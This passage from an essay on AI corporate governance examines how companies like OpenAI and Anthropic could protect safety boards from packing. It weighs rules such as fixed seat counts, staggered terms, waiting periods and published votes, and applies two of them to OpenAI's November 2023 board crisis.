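*Amoral Drift* and Fried and Reiter draw opposite lessons from the same crisis. *Amoral Drift* is more convincing about how it ended, since employees and Microsoft reversed the board's decision without any formal power over who sat on the board. But directors who answered to somebody would probably have prepared their case better, or not acted at all, so Fried and Reiter better explain how the crisis began.

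The law is also more likely to restrain trustees who do too much than trustees who do too little. Some of Anthropic's stockholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes that they might sue trustees who harmed the company, but would be unlikely to sue lax ones who allowed an unsafe but profitable strategy. A failsafe controlled by investors has the same bias.

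Anthropic's failsafe has also changed since Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026. Mowshowitz found that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. Fried and Reiter supported a failsafe because investors needed protection from the trustees, and that reason does not justify giving the power to founders who run the company. The employees are the people *Amoral Drift* warns about, but they understand AI better than most fund managers do, which counts in favour of the new arrangement.

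Protecting a safety board has drawbacks too. Weiss warns that unusual structures may deter the investors and skilled staff that responsible development needs. Fried told Gioino that having to win over the trust or its directors could "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Yet Anthropic's share offering set a record, so investors will evidently accept a trust, at least one that founders and staff can overrule.

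Someone must have the power to change a safety board. That power does the least damage to the board's judgement if its holders gain nothing from the disputed release and cannot change the board quickly or in secret.

### Eight rules

The rules below would each make packing harder. None covers every method.

| Rule | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A size fixed in the charter | Adding or cutting seats | Replacing members | No room for a specialist until someone leaves |
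| Changes that count only for later decisions | Reversing a ruling with new votes | Submitting the same model under a new name | Mistaken rulings last longer |
| Staggered terms | Replacing most members at once | Adding seats | Weak members stay |
| Appointment by someone other than management | Choosing friendly members | Removal and abolition | Bad choices may have no remedy |
| A quorum of independent members | Meeting without the opponents | Leaving seats empty | Absences can stop all business |
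| Published votes and reasons | Secrecy, but no particular method | Packing in public | Less candour, and a risk of revealing secrets |
| A waiting period | Any quick change | Changes planned well ahead | Repairs take longer |
| Consent from an outside body | Any change the rule covers | A body that always agrees | Delay, and the need for expert outsiders |

### Rules about seats

Only a constitutional amendment could permanently set the size of the Supreme Court. In 1954 the Senate approved one that would have kept the Court at nine justices, but the House did not pass it. A company can set the size of its safety board much more easily by putting the number in its charter and requiring someone else's consent to change it.

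A fixed number of seats can keep out qualified people. A limit of four on OpenAI's safety committee, for example, would have kept Paul Christiano, an expert on AI risk, from joining until somebody left. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board's size should grow with its workload. That is sensible, but Roosevelt also gave workload as his reason for adding justices.

Anthropic had a more flexible rule. Before its listing, according to Fried and Reiter, its charter required the trust's consent to change the number of directors, unless the change was an increase and the trust elected at least half of the new directors. Expanding the board from seven directors to nine without that consent would therefore have given the trust at least five of the nine, so the company could not have outvoted the trust's directors by adding seats.

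Fixing the board's size does not stop a company from replacing members, and reversing a vote takes fewer new people that way than by adding seats. Staggered terms slow replacement. Suppose a committee has five members with five-year terms, one ending each year. Reversing a three-to-two decision against the company takes only one replacement in the majority, but the terms of the company's two supporters might end first, so the reversal would take between one and three rounds of appointments. Reversing a unanimous decision would always take three.

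Trustees at Anthropic serve for only one year. *Amoral Drift* argues that such short terms give trustees little time to become loyal to the company's managers, but also little time to feel responsible for the company as an owner would. Longer terms would help build that sense of responsibility, but would also keep a poor trustee in place for years in a field where expertise dates quickly.

Staggered terms also need a rule on removal, or a company could dismiss members early. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and never for a decision on the substance of a case. But the company must not be free to rewrite that code. At Ben & Jerry's, a new term limit removed some of the independent directors, and the rest resigned rather than sign the new owner's version of the code.

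Schuett and colleagues think a board is more independent if it chooses its own new members, since a company that chose them could gradually change the board's direction. But choosing its own members is also how a board becomes the kind of self-appointed guardian that Fried and Reiter describe. As a compromise, an independent committee could nominate candidates and the sitting members could vote on them, so that neither management nor a small group of friends controlled every seat.

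### Rules about votes

A rule requiring a quorum of independent members would have stopped the new Ben & Jerry's board from meeting without a single independent director. But Schuett and colleagues warn that a high quorum can bias a board towards inaction. If a safety board doesn't act, the release has to wait. Otherwise a company could get its way by leaving the independent seats empty.

Voting rules need the same protection, because they can take power from a majority without changing any seats. Fried and Reiter describe a provision in Anthropic's charter that could require certain matters to be approved by either 61 percent of the directors or the director elected by preferred stockholders. The trust's four directors made up only 57 percent of a full board, so they could not approve those matters alone. By October 2026, loops could no longer find the provision in the charter, though an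 unpublished agreement with investors probably still gave the preferred stockholders' director some powers.

Publishing votes and reasons would let outsiders see whether a change to the board followed a ruling against the company, though it would not prevent the change. Publication can also give a weak board some influence, since Schuett and colleagues note that it may provoke a public outcry. If each member's vote were public, management could see whom to replace, but outsiders who saw only the totals would find it harder to notice that a member who opposed management had left. A board could publish the totals at once and release the names and reasons later, after removing dangerous technical details.

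### Rules about timing and consent

If a change of membership applied only to later decisions, two new members could not vote on a model that the committee had just blocked, but they could vote on everything else immediately. The company could get around this rule by adjusting the model slightly and submitting it as a new one. To prevent this, the rule could treat anything built on the same base model as the same case until the company had answered the committee's original objection.

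The drawback is that a mistaken ruling stands until the members who made it change their minds. A milder rule could let new members vote immediately to stop a release but not to permit one, because a mistaken delay is easier to correct than a mistaken release.

A waiting period before new members can vote is a broader and clumsier rule. A thirty-day wait would have kept Christiano from voting until 9 October 2026, after OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Letting the sitting members waive the wait would solve most of this problem, because they would agree if they wanted an expert's help and refuse if their majority was about to lose control. But that majority could also keep a justified critic from voting for a month.

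A long waiting period for membership changes need not slow the board's other work. Meta's Oversight Board must give its members at least eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting, but usually only two days' notice of a remote one.

Roosevelt needed Congress to approve his plan, and the nearest equivalent for an AI developer is a rule that an outsider must consent to changes to its board. Such a rule could cover every method of changing a board, including abolishing it, but it works only if the outsider is willing to refuse. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement.

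Schuett and colleagues raise the possibility of a central organisation that oversees the ethics boards of several AI companies. It could build up expertise and would not depend on a single company. They also expect few companies to accept a strongly independent board, because it would limit the company's power, so a government might have to require outside consent by law. Weiss advises policymakers to look first at who actually holds power in a company, since a structure that looks impressive on paper may change little.

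For a committee like OpenAI's, the rule about later decisions seems to offer the most protection relative to the burden it imposes. It blocks the quickest form of packing and leaves the Foundation free to recruit experts at any time. Requiring outside consent would protect the committee more fully, but it is better suited to rare changes, such as narrowing the committee's powers or abolishing it.

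### Two rules applied to November 2023

The replacement of OpenAI's directors in 2023 shows what such rules might have done in a real dispute. Suppose the nonprofit had already required its board to publish its votes and reasons promptly, and had delayed any change in the board's membership by thirty days. Altman would still have lost his job as chief executive at once, because the delay would have applied only to board seats.

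| Date | What happened | With the two rules |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November | The board dismissed Altman, removed him as a director and gave a brief reason | Altman keeps his board seat until 17 December, and the directors publish their evidence |
| 20 November | More than 700 employees threatened to leave | They can still threaten to leave, but they can read the board's case first |
| 22 November | The directors agreed to Altman's return; three of them left and two people joined | The two newcomers cannot vote until 22 December |

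The waiting period would have protected Altman too. If he and Greg Brockman had kept their seats and Ilya Sutskever had still changed his mind, the original six directors would have split three to three over bringing Altman back. If Altman had abstained because of his personal interest, the vote would have been three to two against his return.

That result assumes that all six directors stayed, but a waiting period cannot stop a director from resigning. If Sutskever, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner had left on 22 November, only Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo would have had votes until 17 December. The rule would have given a majority to the two men the board had just acted against. An exception could bar directors whose removal is pending from voting on that dispute, but D'Angelo would then have had to decide it alone.

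The duty to publish reasons would have made a clearer difference. Toner did not give her fuller public account until six months after the dismissal. Under that duty, employees would have had her account, or something like it, before deciding whether to sign the letter. Some might have hesitated, but many would probably have signed anyway, since they liked working for Altman or stood to lose much of the value of their shares.

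Neither rule would have removed the employees' power to leave. *Amoral Drift* suggests tying their pay to safety, with more shares if the company meets its safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. An outside body such as Anthropic's trust could judge the results, so that a board drifting from its mission could not decide for itself whether the goals had been met. It also notes that safety is hard to measure, and that such awards usually run for three years, while some harms may take much longer to appear. But employees paid partly for safety would have less reason to join a revolt against a board that had blocked a dangerous model.
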